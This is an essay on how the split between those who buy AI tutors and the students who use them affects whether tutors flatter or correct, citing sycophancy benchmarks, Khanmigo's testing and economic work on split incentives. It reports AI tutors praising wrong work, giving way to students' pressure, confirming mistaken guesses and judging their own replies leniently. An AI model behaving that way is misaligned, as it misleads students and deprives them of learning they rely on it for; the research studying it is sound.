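# How buyers' incentives shape whether AI tutors flatter or correct students

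## Who chooses, who pays and who learns

An AI tutor is a program that explains school or university material to a student, sets questions and comments on the answers. Most current ones run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The vendor, the company or nonprofit that sells the tutor or gives it away, often did not build the underlying model. The purchaser, who chooses the tutor and pays for it, may be a school district, a university, a parent or an adult learner. Of these, only the adult learner is also the student. This separation between buyer and student affects whether the tutor points out the student's mistakes.

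Take a fourteen-year-old who has to expand (x + 3)² for homework, writes x² + 9, and asks a tutor to check it. One tutor replies: "Great work! You squared both parts and set it out really neatly. You're getting the hang of this." Another replies: "You've set this out neatly, and you do need both of those squares. Something is missing, though. Put x = 1 into the question and into your answer. Do they match?" (They don't. The question gives 16 and the answer gives 10.)

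Suppose the district, the parent and the student could each keep only one of these tutors. The student would probably prefer the first, which lets them finish for the evening, over the second, which leaves them with more work, unless they have a test tomorrow. With the first tutor, the parent sees a cheerful child and finished homework, and would notice the uncaught mistake only by reading the chat and knowing enough algebra to spot it. The district's administrator sees a completed session with either tutor. All three would presumably keep the second if they could see next month's test results before choosing, but the district may already have renewed its contract by the time those results arrive.

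### Kind and correct at once

Both replies are warm, and both begin by praising the layout. What separates them is whether the praise fits the work.

Agreeableness is how much a tutor praises, reassures and agrees with a student, whether or not the student is right. A fair amount of it is probably good for a nervous fourteen-year-old. Sycophancy is the harmful part of agreeableness, in which the tutor gives agreement or praise that the work does not warrant, such as "Great work!" for a wrong expansion. Truthful feedback tells a student what is wrong as well as what is right, however kindly the tutor puts it. The second reply is both agreeable and truthful. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, call this being "kind-but-correct", and they say explicitly that a warm, cautious or deferential reply is not sycophantic for that reason alone.

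Their definition of sycophancy in tutoring is narrower than the everyday one. The tutor must endorse or substantially blur a misconception it should correct, and must do so after the student has pushed for agreement, for instance by claiming that the class notes back them up or by pleading not to hear that they are wrong. The first reply above is just an error under that definition, because the student only asked for a check. The distinction makes sense for a benchmark, which needs to separate giving way under pressure from not knowing the answer. It matters less to a purchaser, because unearned praise misleads students about as badly whether or not they asked for it.

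Praise and agreement also come apart. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, point out that a model can reject an answer while gushing over it, or accept one without any praise at all. They score the excess. If P is the amount of praise in a reply and W the amount that the situation warrants, then

excess praise = max(0, P − W)

and W rises with the difference between the quality of the contribution and what one would expect from that person. "Great job" is therefore fine for a five-year-old who gets a sum right and excessive for an engineer who gets the same sum right. A cold tutor never scores as sycophantic on this measure, however discouraging it is, because the score stops at zero.

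It also follows that nobody can judge the praise in a transcript without knowing something about the student, and even then people differ. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two American school educators, each with more than thirty years in the classroom, to mark which replies contained excessive praise. The two agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a purchasing officer has little hope of judging praise reliably. Wrong answers are easier to judge, because anyone who can do the algebra can see that x² + 9 needed correcting. The danger is real, too. In simulated exchanges, *Check My Work?* (2025) found that one small model's accuracy shifted by up to 15% depending on the answer the student mentioned.

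### Four routes to a student

A tutor usually reaches a student in one of four ways, and each spreads the choosing, paying and losing differently.

| Route | Who chooses | Who pays | Who uses it | Who bears the loss if nothing is learned | What the chooser sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District or school licence | Administrators, school board, sometimes teachers | District, sometimes with donors | Pupils and teachers | Pupils first; later the teachers who must reteach, and the district through its test scores | Usage reports, teachers' opinions, test scores that mix many causes |
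| University licence | Central administration, sometimes with a committee | University | Students and staff | Students | Activated accounts, surveys |
| Family or adult subscription | Parent, or the adult learner | The same person | Child, or the adult learner | Child, and the parent's money; or the adult learner | Chats if the parent reads them, mood, grades; an adult sees the whole exchange |
| Free product from a general AI company | Student | The company, from advertising or other income | Student | Student | The whole exchange, but often not the mistakes in it |

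The district licence is the classic case of students using a tutor that someone else chose. Khan Academy's *Find the best plans for your schools* lists its learning platform, which includes the AI tutor Khanmigo, at $10 per student a year for schools and districts that need 1,000 licences or fewer, and administrators get reports. Khan Academy is a nonprofit, and donors sometimes cover part of the cost. Its *Oklahoma Districts Invited to Join a Reimagined, AI-Powered Learning Experience* gives a price of $2 or $5 per student for 2026–27, thanks to local philanthropy. Donors there help pay for a tutor that districts license and students use.

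The gap between buyers and users predates AI. Companies selling to schools complained to Education Week (2014) that "the buyers are not the end-users." They worried that boards and administrators bought products without knowing whether teachers and students would like them, which is a separate question from whether anyone would learn. AI can also reach a school without anyone there choosing it. A Pennsylvania principal told Apfel, in *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* (2026), that some tools his school already used turned out to have AI built in, and that no one had told the school.

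Among universities, the best-documented case is California State University, which serves about 470,000 students. According to NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026), it signed a $17 million contract with OpenAI without competitive bidding for ChatGPT Edu, a version made for universities, then renewed at $13 million a year for three years. Local News Matters (2026) calls it OpenAI's largest partnership with a higher education institution and counts another 63,000 faculty and staff. The renewal therefore comes to roughly $24 per person per year. ChatGPT Edu is more a general assistant than a tutor, but students do study with it.

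People on campus dispute who chose it. Faculty petitioned against renewal, while the system's chief information officer told NPR that an advisory committee of students, faculty and staff had recommended it unanimously. An internal planning document from before the first contract described the partnership as "a huge branding opp[ortunity]". The university would gain that benefit whether or not students learned more. The document doesn't show that branding decided the matter, however, and the university says that OpenAI was the most cost-effective option.

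The university can count activated accounts and survey opinion, but neither measures learning. The Poly Post's *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (2026) reports that about 47% of staff and students have activated their accounts since the first contract. More than 94,000 people responded to the university's survey in autumn 2025. About 64% of students said that AI had positively affected their learning, and the chief information officer cited that kind of response as a sign of strong support. Roughly 65% also said they were sceptical that AI was benefiting education overall. A student whom a chatbot had wrongly reassured all term could honestly say that AI had helped them learn.

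In the same survey, around 84% of students said they used ChatGPT, but only about a quarter of those used the university's version, and the vast majority used the free one. So even where an administration picks the tutor, students still choose for themselves. A vendor whose licensed tutor corrects students has to compete with a free alternative.

With family subscriptions, the buyer is much closer to the student. Khan Academy's *For parents* page lists Khanmigo at $4 a month or $44 a year for up to ten children. Parents can read each child's chats and receive alerts about flagged content. The page also advertises a tutor that "never gives the answer", so at least one vendor thinks some parents will pay for a little difficulty. An adult who subscribes for themselves fills every role in the table.

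Students usually choose the free product themselves, and their parents may not know. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers and their parents. It found that 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots and 54% had used one for help with schoolwork, while only about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved users it identifies as 13 to 17 into a separate version of ChatGPT. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a Study Mode that works through guiding questions, and says a parent or teenager can set hours when it is on by default. Parents who link their accounts can manage some settings, and OpenAI notifies them in limited high-risk situations, but they cannot read the chats, as Ticong notes in *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* (2026). They can therefore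 switch on a more demanding tutor but cannot see how it responds to their child's mistakes.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that advertisements may appear on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan, but not on university accounts or accounts that the company identifies as belonging to under-18s. An adult student on the free plan may therefore bring in some advertising money, while a student identified as under 18 brings in none. OpenAI bears the cost of serving the younger student, presumably to win future customers. In the blog post *The Yes-Bot Problem* (2025), the education researcher Punya Mishra doubts that AI companies have any incentive to make their models less agreeable, because they depend on engagement. OpenAI says that it does not optimise for time spent. Mishra's suspicion and OpenAI's statement about itself are both weak evidence, and the product's actual behaviour would be stronger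 evidence.

### How much money is involved

The usual market-size figures come from market research firms, which have an interest in making markets look large and fast-growing. *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026) cites one of these firms, Grand View Research, which put American education technology revenue, including computers, at almost $48 billion in 2024 and revenue from AI in education at about $2.5 billion in 2025. The second figure is the relevant one, but it still covers much more than tutors.

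These estimates are rough. GlobeNewswire's *K12 Education Technology Analysis Report 2026* (2026), a press release for a different paid report, puts school technology worldwide at $39.92 billion in 2026, less than Grand View's total for the United States alone two years earlier. Some of the gap must come from differences in what each firm counts, but both figures are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

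Interest among purchasers has grown. The school technology association CoSN surveyed 607 American education technology leaders in early 2026 and found that 46% saw potential for AI to have a positive effect on student tutoring, up from 7% a year before (*U.S. State of EdTech 2026*, 2026).

### Split incentives and goods that buyers cannot judge

A split incentive arises when one party chooses or pays and another bears the consequences. The textbook example is a landlord who buys a cheap, wasteful refrigerator because the tenant pays the electricity bill. The landlord may mean no harm, but the waste costs them nothing. A district that licenses a flattering tutor is in a similar but milder position, because poor test scores eventually affect it too. The tools districts provide can also differ greatly from the ones people use. Sequeira reports a count by the software company Instructure in which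 districts had access to 3,001 digital tools on average, while students and educators used four.

The other difficulty is that learning is hard to see. Economists call a product a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality well even after using it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) starts from car and washing-machine repairs, where the customer pays the bill and still wonders whether the work was necessary, or whether the mechanic did it at all. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) explain that in such markets the seller knows more than the buyer before the sale and often afterwards.

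*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck et al., 2011) compares two versions of the idea in the literature. In the first, buyers don't know what they need but can tell afterwards how well off they are, as when a repaired car runs again. In the second, quality remains hard to judge even after purchase, as with organic vegetables that look like any others. Tutoring mainly fits the second version, because learning the wrong rule feels much like learning the right one. It also partly fits the first, since the student who wrote x² + 9 had to ask for help because they didn't know which correction was needed.

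How bad this is depends on the visibility of learning, which is the share of a real difference in learning that the purchaser can observe before deciding whether to renew. Suppose a class would score ten points higher on an algebra test after a year with the correcting tutor than after a year with the flattering one. If the district can detect two of those points by renewal time, visibility is one fifth. The other eight points don't affect the contract. They may show up after the deadline, or be hard to separate from other influences on scores, such as a new teacher or another chatbot that half the class uses at home.

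Vendors provide little evidence that their products work, so purchasers often have to decide without it. Apfel reports that EdReports, a nonprofit that reviews teaching materials, examined ten curriculum and technology providers in 2026 and found only one with third-party evidence that its AI features improved learning. Ten is a small sample, and a trade-association representative replied that for some vendors the research "just may not be there yet".

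Split incentives and low visibility can occur separately. A district that could see all ten points would have good reason to drop the flattering tutor, even though its administrators don't use it themselves. An adult learner who pays for a subscription has no split incentive, but may still keep using a flattering tutor for a year because it praises them every evening and they don't take the exam until June.

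## How vendors set a tutor's agreeableness, and what it does to learning

A vendor sets much of a tutor's agreeableness before any student logs in. It chooses a language model, writes the instructions that accompany every conversation, and may train the model further. It also decides when the tutor may reveal an answer and what to test before release. Buyers see very little of this, and a vendor can make several of these decisions by leaving the underlying model unchanged.

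### The base model

Many vendors rent their model from a company such as OpenAI or Google. When a student types a message, the vendor's software sends it to that company, along with the conversation so far and the vendor's instructions, and receives a reply. The vendor controls what it sends, but the model stays the same. Developers train these models partly on which replies people prefer, and Kasneci and Kasneci point out that such training can favour smooth conversation over correction.

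A tutor therefore starts out about as agreeable as the model underneath it, and stays that way unless the vendor pays to change it. The vendor might pay for staff to write and test instructions, software that checks the student's maths, further training, or a more expensive model. Leaving the model alone costs nothing, and few buyers would notice the difference where they can't easily see how much students are learning. The tutor's agreeableness can also change when the developer updates the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic.

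A cheaper model can make this worse. *Check My Work?* tested five OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding an answer that the student had in mind. With the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned a wrong one. Accuracy could therefore differ by about 30 points between two students asking the same question, with the worse help going to the one who already had it wrong. For the larger GPT-4o, the gap was 8 points. These models are now old, and even among them size did not fully predict the effect, since GPT-4.1 was easier to sway than the older GPT-4o.

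Recent models still differ widely in how often they give in to a student who is wrong. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models correct solutions to 200 engineering problems about trusses, the triangulated frames that hold up bridges and roofs. A simulated student insisted that each solution was wrong, citing friends, the professor and the answer key. On problems that each model had solved by itself, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution 1.6% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash, whose weights anyone can download, 50%.

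Skill at solving the problems was a poor predictor of whether a model would stand by correct work. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked second at solving and seventh at standing by correct work. A vendor that moved from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon would gain 3 points in solving and 28 in standing by correct work, so vendors can also benefit from the behaviour they inherit from a model. The test used a single wording and ran once per problem. It also never had the student ask neutrally, so some of the rejections may reflect a general tendency to doubt correct work.

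Switching models is technically easy, but finding out whether a switch helped students takes a live experiment. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Khan Academy builds Khanmigo and gives an example in which switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 takes one line in a settings file.

### Standing instructions

The cheapest way to change a rented model is the system prompt, text that the vendor writes once and its software sends before every conversation. Khan Academy's Kristen DiCerbo told Education Week in 2025 that an early experiment, before Khanmigo existed, used a prompt instructing the model to be a Socratic tutor and lead the student to the answer instead of giving it. Early models did not readily follow such instructions. According to AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education*,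 the prompts used capital letters and warned that the "fate of the world depends on you not giving the answer".

ChatGPT's study mode started the same way. Its guiding questions came from custom instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers and learning scientists, according to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025). OpenAI chose instructions because it could revise them quickly, and accepted that this would mean "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. At launch, students who tired of the questions could switch study mode off mid-conversation and return to the ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI has since added more study tools to the teenagers' version, including flashcards and quizzes in October 2026, according to its *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*.

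Models have become better at following such instructions, but they are still imperfect. *SIT-Eval* (2026) gave models a prompt with twelve tutoring rules, tested them on 100 maths problems and marked every turn. The top two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 84.3% and 79.0% for following the rules.

A system prompt can also make a tutor much worse without making it look less capable. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) built two chatbots on GPT-4.1 and instructed one to be sycophantic. When a question contained a misconception, an AI judge rated the sycophantic chatbot as more validating 90% of the time. But the two scored 82% and 80% on a standard set of college computer science questions. A district that tested both on plain exam questions would have seen little difference between them.

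The other chatbot was not instructed to correct anyone. A separate model that had seen the solutions gave both chatbots notes on what the student had misunderstood, and the chatbot without the sycophantic instructions mostly used them to correct the student. Telling a model what the student has misunderstood may therefore help as much as telling it to be strict.

### Further training

A vendor with more money can change the model itself. Google did this with LearnLM, a model it trained further for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools, using Eedi's maths platform. Human tutors checked every LearnLM message before it went out, and approved 76.4% with at most a trivial edit. Pupils who had worked with LearnLM got the first question of the next topic right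 66.2% of the time, against 60.7% for those who had a human tutor alone.

The plausible range for that difference is −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the true advantage could be zero. The trial also didn't isolate the effect of the extra training, because LearnLM was given a Socratic prompt, the pupil's wrong answer, an explanation of the misconception behind it and a human supervisor. Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its general Gemini models, which power the Guided Learning mode in its Gemini app. Other vendors can now get some of that training when they pay to use Gemini, without paying for it separately.

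Researchers have also trained small open models to tutor. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) compares several, including one trained in a simulated classroom through reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies. The paper scores the tutors on whether they identify the mistake, locate it, offer guidance and suggest a next step for the student. These criteria are sensible, but a model could meet all four in its first reply and still back down when the student objects. Kasneci and Kasneci note that training a model to teach well does not by itself guarantee that it will resist that kind of pressure.

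### When to reveal the answer

Khanmigo originally had a rule against ever giving students the answer. Khan Academy changed the rule after pilots with about 5,100 students in five American districts during 2025–26, according to its *Built in the Open*. Before a student submits an answer, Khanmigo now encourages an attempt and offers gentle hints. After a wrong answer, it can be more direct and walk the student through the work and what went wrong. Khan Academy scheduled this version for all its district partners in summer 2026, but its page for parents promises the stricter rule.

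Vendors have a good reason to make tutors hold answers back. Apostolakis and colleagues cite a randomised trial of nearly a thousand high school students in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved practice scores but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17%. A version with teaching guardrails largely removed the harm.

Withholding answers is separate from giving truthful feedback, though. A tutor could refuse to reveal that (x + 3)² expands to x² + 6x + 9 and still praise a student who wrote x² + 9, or it could show the full solution and point out the missing term. Khanmigo's exercises limit the damage a flattering model could do, because students get immediate corrective feedback when they submit an answer, and the chatbot has access to the problem they are working on. Homework from elsewhere comes without an answer key, so for maths problems Khanmigo first has a reasoning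 model work out a solution for the tutor to refer to.

A stricter rule can also have side effects. Khanmigo uses a helper program, the Math Agent, to check the student's maths and pass its findings to the tutor. Udeshi and colleagues report that when Khan Academy limited the agent to checking the maths and stopped it from adding general guidance, the tutor gave away the final answer 85.5% less often. But cognitive engagement, a measure of whether students reason for themselves or just ask for the answer, fell by 18%, probably because students who didn't get the answer kept asking for it. Conversations also grew 7.7% longer, which a vendor tracking only the number of turns, a typical usage metric, would have counted as an improvement.

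### Tests before release

Khan Academy first tests new versions of Khanmigo offline on saved material, including 63 conversations in which Khanmigo had given an answer away. It then compares versions on real students. The main measure for exercises is next-item correctness, which is how often a student who has just used Khanmigo gets the next problem right without help.

Khan Academy says it adopts a change if there is more than a 95% chance that it improves the target measure and if other measures, such as maths errors, don't get worse. In about twenty tests between October 2025 and April 2026, one of the more useful changes gave the tutor a summary of the student's recent work, which raised next-item correctness by 3.4%. This metric tracks learning more closely than most usage metrics do, although the next problem comes in the same session and tests the same skill.

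Sycophancy could still go undetected. The maths-error measure combines cases where the tutor accepts a student's invalid maths with cases where it rejects valid work and with the tutor's own mistakes. The AI judge behind the measure misses about 41% of errors, and Khan Academy plans to improve the judge. The offline tests assess one reply at a time, so they would catch a tutor that corrects a student and then backs down only if the saved conversation included the student's objection.

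### What happens when the student pushes back

Kasneci and Kasneci built their benchmark, EduFrameTrap, to test this. It contains 360 misconceptions, 60 each in mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. One language model wrote them and another checked them. In each dialogue the student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes for agreement, and the tutor gives a second reply, which is the only one scored.

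The push takes one of three forms. For example, a student may think that (x + 3)² is x² + 9. In a context switch, the student borrows an idea from a more advanced topic, such as that the middle term vanishes in arithmetic modulo 2, which is true but doesn't apply to the homework. Under authority pressure, the student says that the class notes give x² + 9. Under social pressure, the student pleads not to be told they are wrong. Each form comes at three levels of confidence, which makes nine dialogues per misconception.

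Kasneci and Kasneci tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 252 of the misconceptions and got 4,529 usable second replies. GPT-5.2 gave way in 14.2% of its dialogues and Claude in 14.0%, but the two models had quite different weaknesses.

| Pressure | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Context switch | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Social | 18.1% | 8.9% |

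Claude and GPT-5.2 look equal on their totals, but they give way to different kinds of pressure. For a nervous fourteen-year-old, Claude looks like the safer choice, since it gave way to pleading half as often as GPT-5.2. For a keen student who reads ahead and misapplies what they find, GPT-5.2 looks better, especially in mathematics, where Claude gave way to 26.2% of context switches. GPT-5.2 responded in much the same way however confidently the student spoke.

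Scoring these replies was difficult, which matters to any vendor that uses one model to check another. The two models that wrote the replies also judged them. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies as sycophantic, while Claude flagged 14.1% of them. GPT-5.2 was also lenient towards Claude, flagging 5.3% of its replies where Claude flagged 13.9%, so favouritism alone doesn't explain the gap. Kasneci and Kasneci settled all 530 disagreements themselves and found sycophancy in 520. They also checked 98 usable replies on which the judges had agreed, and reclassified ten passes as failures. If that rate held for all the agreed passes, the overall sycophancy rate would be about 23% instead of 14%, although 98 replies is a small sample.

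Kasneci and Kasneci don't present their rates as typical of AI tutors. They used artificial dialogues and tested only two models, and a different system prompt could change the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer models.

Tests of newer models suggest that noticing mistakes is no longer the main difficulty. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026), an automatic marker scored four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant, at 91.5% to 100% for identifying a student's mistake. Apostolakis and colleagues tested thirteen models on flawed truss solutions. When a student simply asked whether the work was correct, the models found the faulty step 90% to 100% of the time. The solutions were neatly typed, with one planted error each, so real homework would be harder. The best of the newest models also held firm when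 a student persistently doubted correct work, but this doesn't show that they would hold firm against a student who defends a wrong answer.

*Educational Sycophancy in Multi-Turn Student Interactions with Large Language Models* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, tested eleven models in simulated school mathematics conversations. After a model had answered correctly, it was especially likely to switch to the student's wrong answer if the student appealed to authority. Objections with reasons did the least harm. When students doubted their own correct reasoning, models tended to diagnose misconceptions that weren't there. The result on authority is the most worrying for schools, because a conscientious student who has copied the board wrongly will naturally quote their notes.

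### What agreement does to learners

All of these tests use simulated students. To measure the effect on real ones, Bo and colleagues recruited 24 undergraduates at one university who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes to repair one faulty program with the sycophantic chatbot and the same time to repair another with the ordinary one. On a scale where 0% means no improvement and 100% means the performance of a fully repaired program, students averaged 49.3% with the ordinary chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one. They asked questions based on misconceptions about equally often with both chatbots, but spent much more of their time following bad leads with the sycophantic one.

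Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) described no difference related to sycophancy between the two chatbots, and they rated both about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. One student blamed their own uninformed questions for a poor result with the sycophantic chatbot. If these reactions are common, a school that surveys its students about a flattering tutor will hear very few complaints.

The evidence on what students learned is weaker than the evidence on how they performed. In quizzes before and after using the chatbots, the ordinary chatbot, but not the sycophantic one, made students significantly less confident in their wrong beliefs. Neither significantly changed their confidence in beliefs that were already correct, and the number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two. Results varied widely between students, and nobody tested the students again later.

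A tutor can mislead by agreement even if everything it says is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, give a simple model of this. A learner has seen some evidence, d₀, and settles on a hypothesis, h\*. An unbiased tutor would draw its next example, d₁, from everything that the true rule allows. An agreeable tutor draws it from p(d | h\*), the examples one would expect if the learner were right. If the learner treats that example as independent evidence, then on average over learners and examples

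E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

where h is any hypothesis. As a group, the learners are no nearer the truth than before, because the examples only reflect what they already believed. Each individual learner, meanwhile, tends to grow surer of their own h\*. A student who believes that you square each part separately, and whose tutor offers (3x)² = 9x² as a further example, has seen a correct piece of algebra and come away more convinced of a mistake.

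Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 adults, who saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had three rounds to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". GPT-5.1 supplied further examples. When the examples were random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With the unmodified model, only 5.9% did, statistically indistinguishable from the 8.4% with a version instructed to confirm people's guesses. Confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale with the unmodified model and fell by 56.8 points with the random examples.

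This is direct evidence that vendors inherit agreeableness from the underlying model, since nobody had told the unmodified model to confirm anything. A version instructed to make people feel clever did no worse, at 11.8%, so open flattery wasn't the main cause either. The choice of examples seems to matter more, and it is much harder to spot in a transcript than praise like "Great work!"

However, the task was an abstract puzzle for adults and took about five minutes. Examples chosen to contradict people's guesses led to a discovery rate of 14.1%, not significantly higher than the rate with confirming examples. More people also left early when they saw random examples, which were the most informative. About 16% of them never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the model confirmed. A vendor worried about students logging off might wrongly conclude that its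 tutor should confirm their guesses.

Teaching people to use AI more critically seems to help only a little. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 adults rank items for survival scenarios with help from GPT-4o. The more of a person's errors the model repeated in its advice, the worse that person's final ranking tended to be. Training people in how to question the model made the model less likely to copy their wrong items in the same positions, but did not reduce how many errors it carried over.

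### When softer correction is better

Kasneci and Kasneci present a serious case for some agreeableness, though it opposes their own view. They cite reviews of feedback by Kluger and DeNisi (1996) and by Hattie and Timperley (2007). Feedback sometimes makes performance worse, and its effect depends heavily on how the teacher delivers it. Strong correction can make some learners less engaged or less persistent. On this view, part of what the benchmark counts as capitulation is a reasonable trade-off between accuracy and a student's feelings.

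The human tutors in the LearnLM Team's trial acted on something like this view. Their most common reason for editing the model's messages (44.3% of edits) was to adjust the pace so that pupils didn't become exasperated. Another 19.5% of edits changed the persona or tone. One tutor described LearnLM pressing a pupil to explain a correct answer, and the pupil replying, "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" If a tutor never lets anything go, students may quit and miss feedback that would have helped them.

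These edits mostly concerned how long to keep questioning a student and in what tone. They give little reason to tell a student that a wrong answer is right. In the difficult cases between these two, a tutor reassures the student, concedes part of the point and leaves the correction vague. Kasneci and Kasneci count such a reply as a failure if it substantially blurs the misconception, and many of the replies their judges disagreed about were of this kind. Someone who puts more weight on keeping students working would pass some of these replies and get a failure rate below 14%.

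These studies don't provide evidence on long-term learning, which could settle part of this argument. Kasneci and Kasneci say they have not shown that failures on their benchmark lead to lasting misconceptions. The debugging and number-rule experiments tested adults and measured effects within minutes. The LearnLM trial followed school pupils to their next topic, but it compared supervised AI with human tutors and with written hints, and had no flattering tutor. The missing experiment would give some classes a flattering tutor and others a correcting one for a term or more, then test everyone without AI some months later. It would also have to count the students who stopped using each tutor, since a correcting tutor could teach more per session but less overall if enough of them gave up.

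## A model of split incentives applied to feedback

Without such an experiment, the best measurements of what happens when one party chooses and another lives with the choice come from rented housing. The landlord buys the insulation, but in most rentals the tenant pays for the heat. Tenants who can't tell at a viewing whether a flat is well insulated won't pay extra rent for insulation, so the landlord may never recover its cost.

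### The rented home

Gillingham, Harding and Rapson (2011), in *Split Incentives in Residential Energy Consumption*, looked for this effect in a 2003 survey of about 21,000 Californian households. Homes occupied by owners who paid for the heating were roughly 20% more likely to have attic insulation and 13% more likely to have wall insulation, though the wall figure is less certain. The comparison controls for factors such as home size, climate and household income.

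One result fits the theory less well. Owners who lived in their homes but did not pay for the heating or cooling were also more likely to have attic insulation, by about 23%. Gillingham and colleagues suspect that whoever paid those bills had also helped construct the building. Such homes are rare, but some of the 20% may reflect what people look for in a home they buy for themselves.

The split also affects how the person who doesn't pay behaves. Households that paid for their own heat were 16% more likely to change the setting at night than those that didn't. American renters whose landlords pay for heating run up an extra $590 million in heating costs a year, according to Georgia Tech's report of an analysis by its economist Dylan Brewer.

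These changes in behaviour are clear, but the total waste in California was small. Gillingham and colleagues estimated, on deliberately generous assumptions, that removing the split incentives entirely would save at most 2% of household gas and 1% of household electricity. Most Californian households owned their homes, and insulation differed only moderately between owned and rented homes.

Myers (2020), in *Asymmetric information in residential rental markets*, asked whether tenants know what a home will cost to heat. Myers compared homes in the northeastern United States that burn oil with homes that burn gas, a method described in *Does Asymmetric Information in Residential Rental Markets Lead to an Energy Efficiency Gap?* (Myers, 2013). When the price of one fuel rises relative to the other, homes that use it become more expensive to heat. Rents moved with fuel costs when landlords paid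 for the heat, but when tenants paid, Myers could not rule out that fuel costs had no effect on rents. Tenants who knew the heating costs would have insisted on lower rents in the homes that had become expensive to heat.

Singhal, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Split-incentives in energy efficiency investments?*, report Myers's estimate that energy use would be 1% to 3% lower if tenants were properly informed. They compared German flats for sale to owner-occupiers with flats for rent, using advertisements from 2019 to 2021. The energy efficiency of the two groups differed by at most 6% on average, which cost a tenant at most about €25 a year.

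One reason Singhal and colleagues suggest for this small gap is that German apartment blocks often contain both tenants and owner-occupiers, and the owners decide together on the roof and the central heating. Tenants therefore benefit from the votes of neighbours who pay their own heating bills. Pupils might benefit in the same way if a vendor sold the same tutor to schools and to adults studying for a professional exam, provided those adults insisted on correction.

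So a split incentive doesn't necessarily do much damage. I expect it to do somewhat more in tutoring, however, because a tenant in a draughty flat at least gets a heating bill. A student whose tutor missed a mistake gets no such warning until a test, and even then the result won't show when the problem began.

Gillingham and colleagues suggest requiring landlords to disclose insulation quality on the lease. The energy-efficiency group ACEEE (2022) also argues that energy labels could motivate landlords to improve their rentals. A similar label for a tutor would have to be based on what students learned, which takes much longer to measure than the thickness of attic insulation.

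### When a bad repair looks like a good one

Economists used to sort goods by when buyers discover their quality. As Dulleck et al. explain, shoppers can inspect clothes before buying them but have to drink a wine to judge it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, such as repairs.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer model car repair as four cases, in which the car has a small fault or a big one and the mechanic does a cheap job or an expensive one. The customer drives away satisfied in three of them, including when the mechanic does an expensive job on a small fault, such as replacing the engine of a car that needed oil. The customer learns what the car needed only when the mechanic does a cheap job on a big fault and the car still doesn't run.

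A tutor can leave a serious mistake uncorrected and still satisfy the student. If a student expands (x + 3)² as x² + 9, replying "Great work!" takes less effort than explaining the missing 6x, and the student still finishes the evening happy.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory, experts in a repair market can stay honest at no extra cost if customers are alike, each customer is in effect tied to the expert who made the diagnosis, and customers can either verify which job the expert did or hold the expert liable for a cheap job that fails.

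When customers can verify the job but have no legal protection, prices keep the expert honest. Suppose a garage earns $100 on every repair, whether it changes the oil or replaces the engine. It gains nothing by recommending the wrong repair, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an expert in that position will be honest. If it earned $100 on an oil change and $500 on a new engine, it would recommend new engines to everybody, and customers who saw the prices would realize this.

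An AI tutor sold at a flat price per student fails this test. The vendor receives the same $10 whether the software checks each line of algebra or just praises the layout. If careful checking costs more, the vendor makes more profit from flattery.

In the theory's worst case, customers can neither verify which job was done nor hold the expert liable. Every expert then does the cheap job and charges for the expensive one. Customers expect this, so they buy only if the cheap job is worth the price. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of the cheap job, but nobody offers the better one. This is discouraging for a purchaser who hopes competition among vendors will solve the problem.

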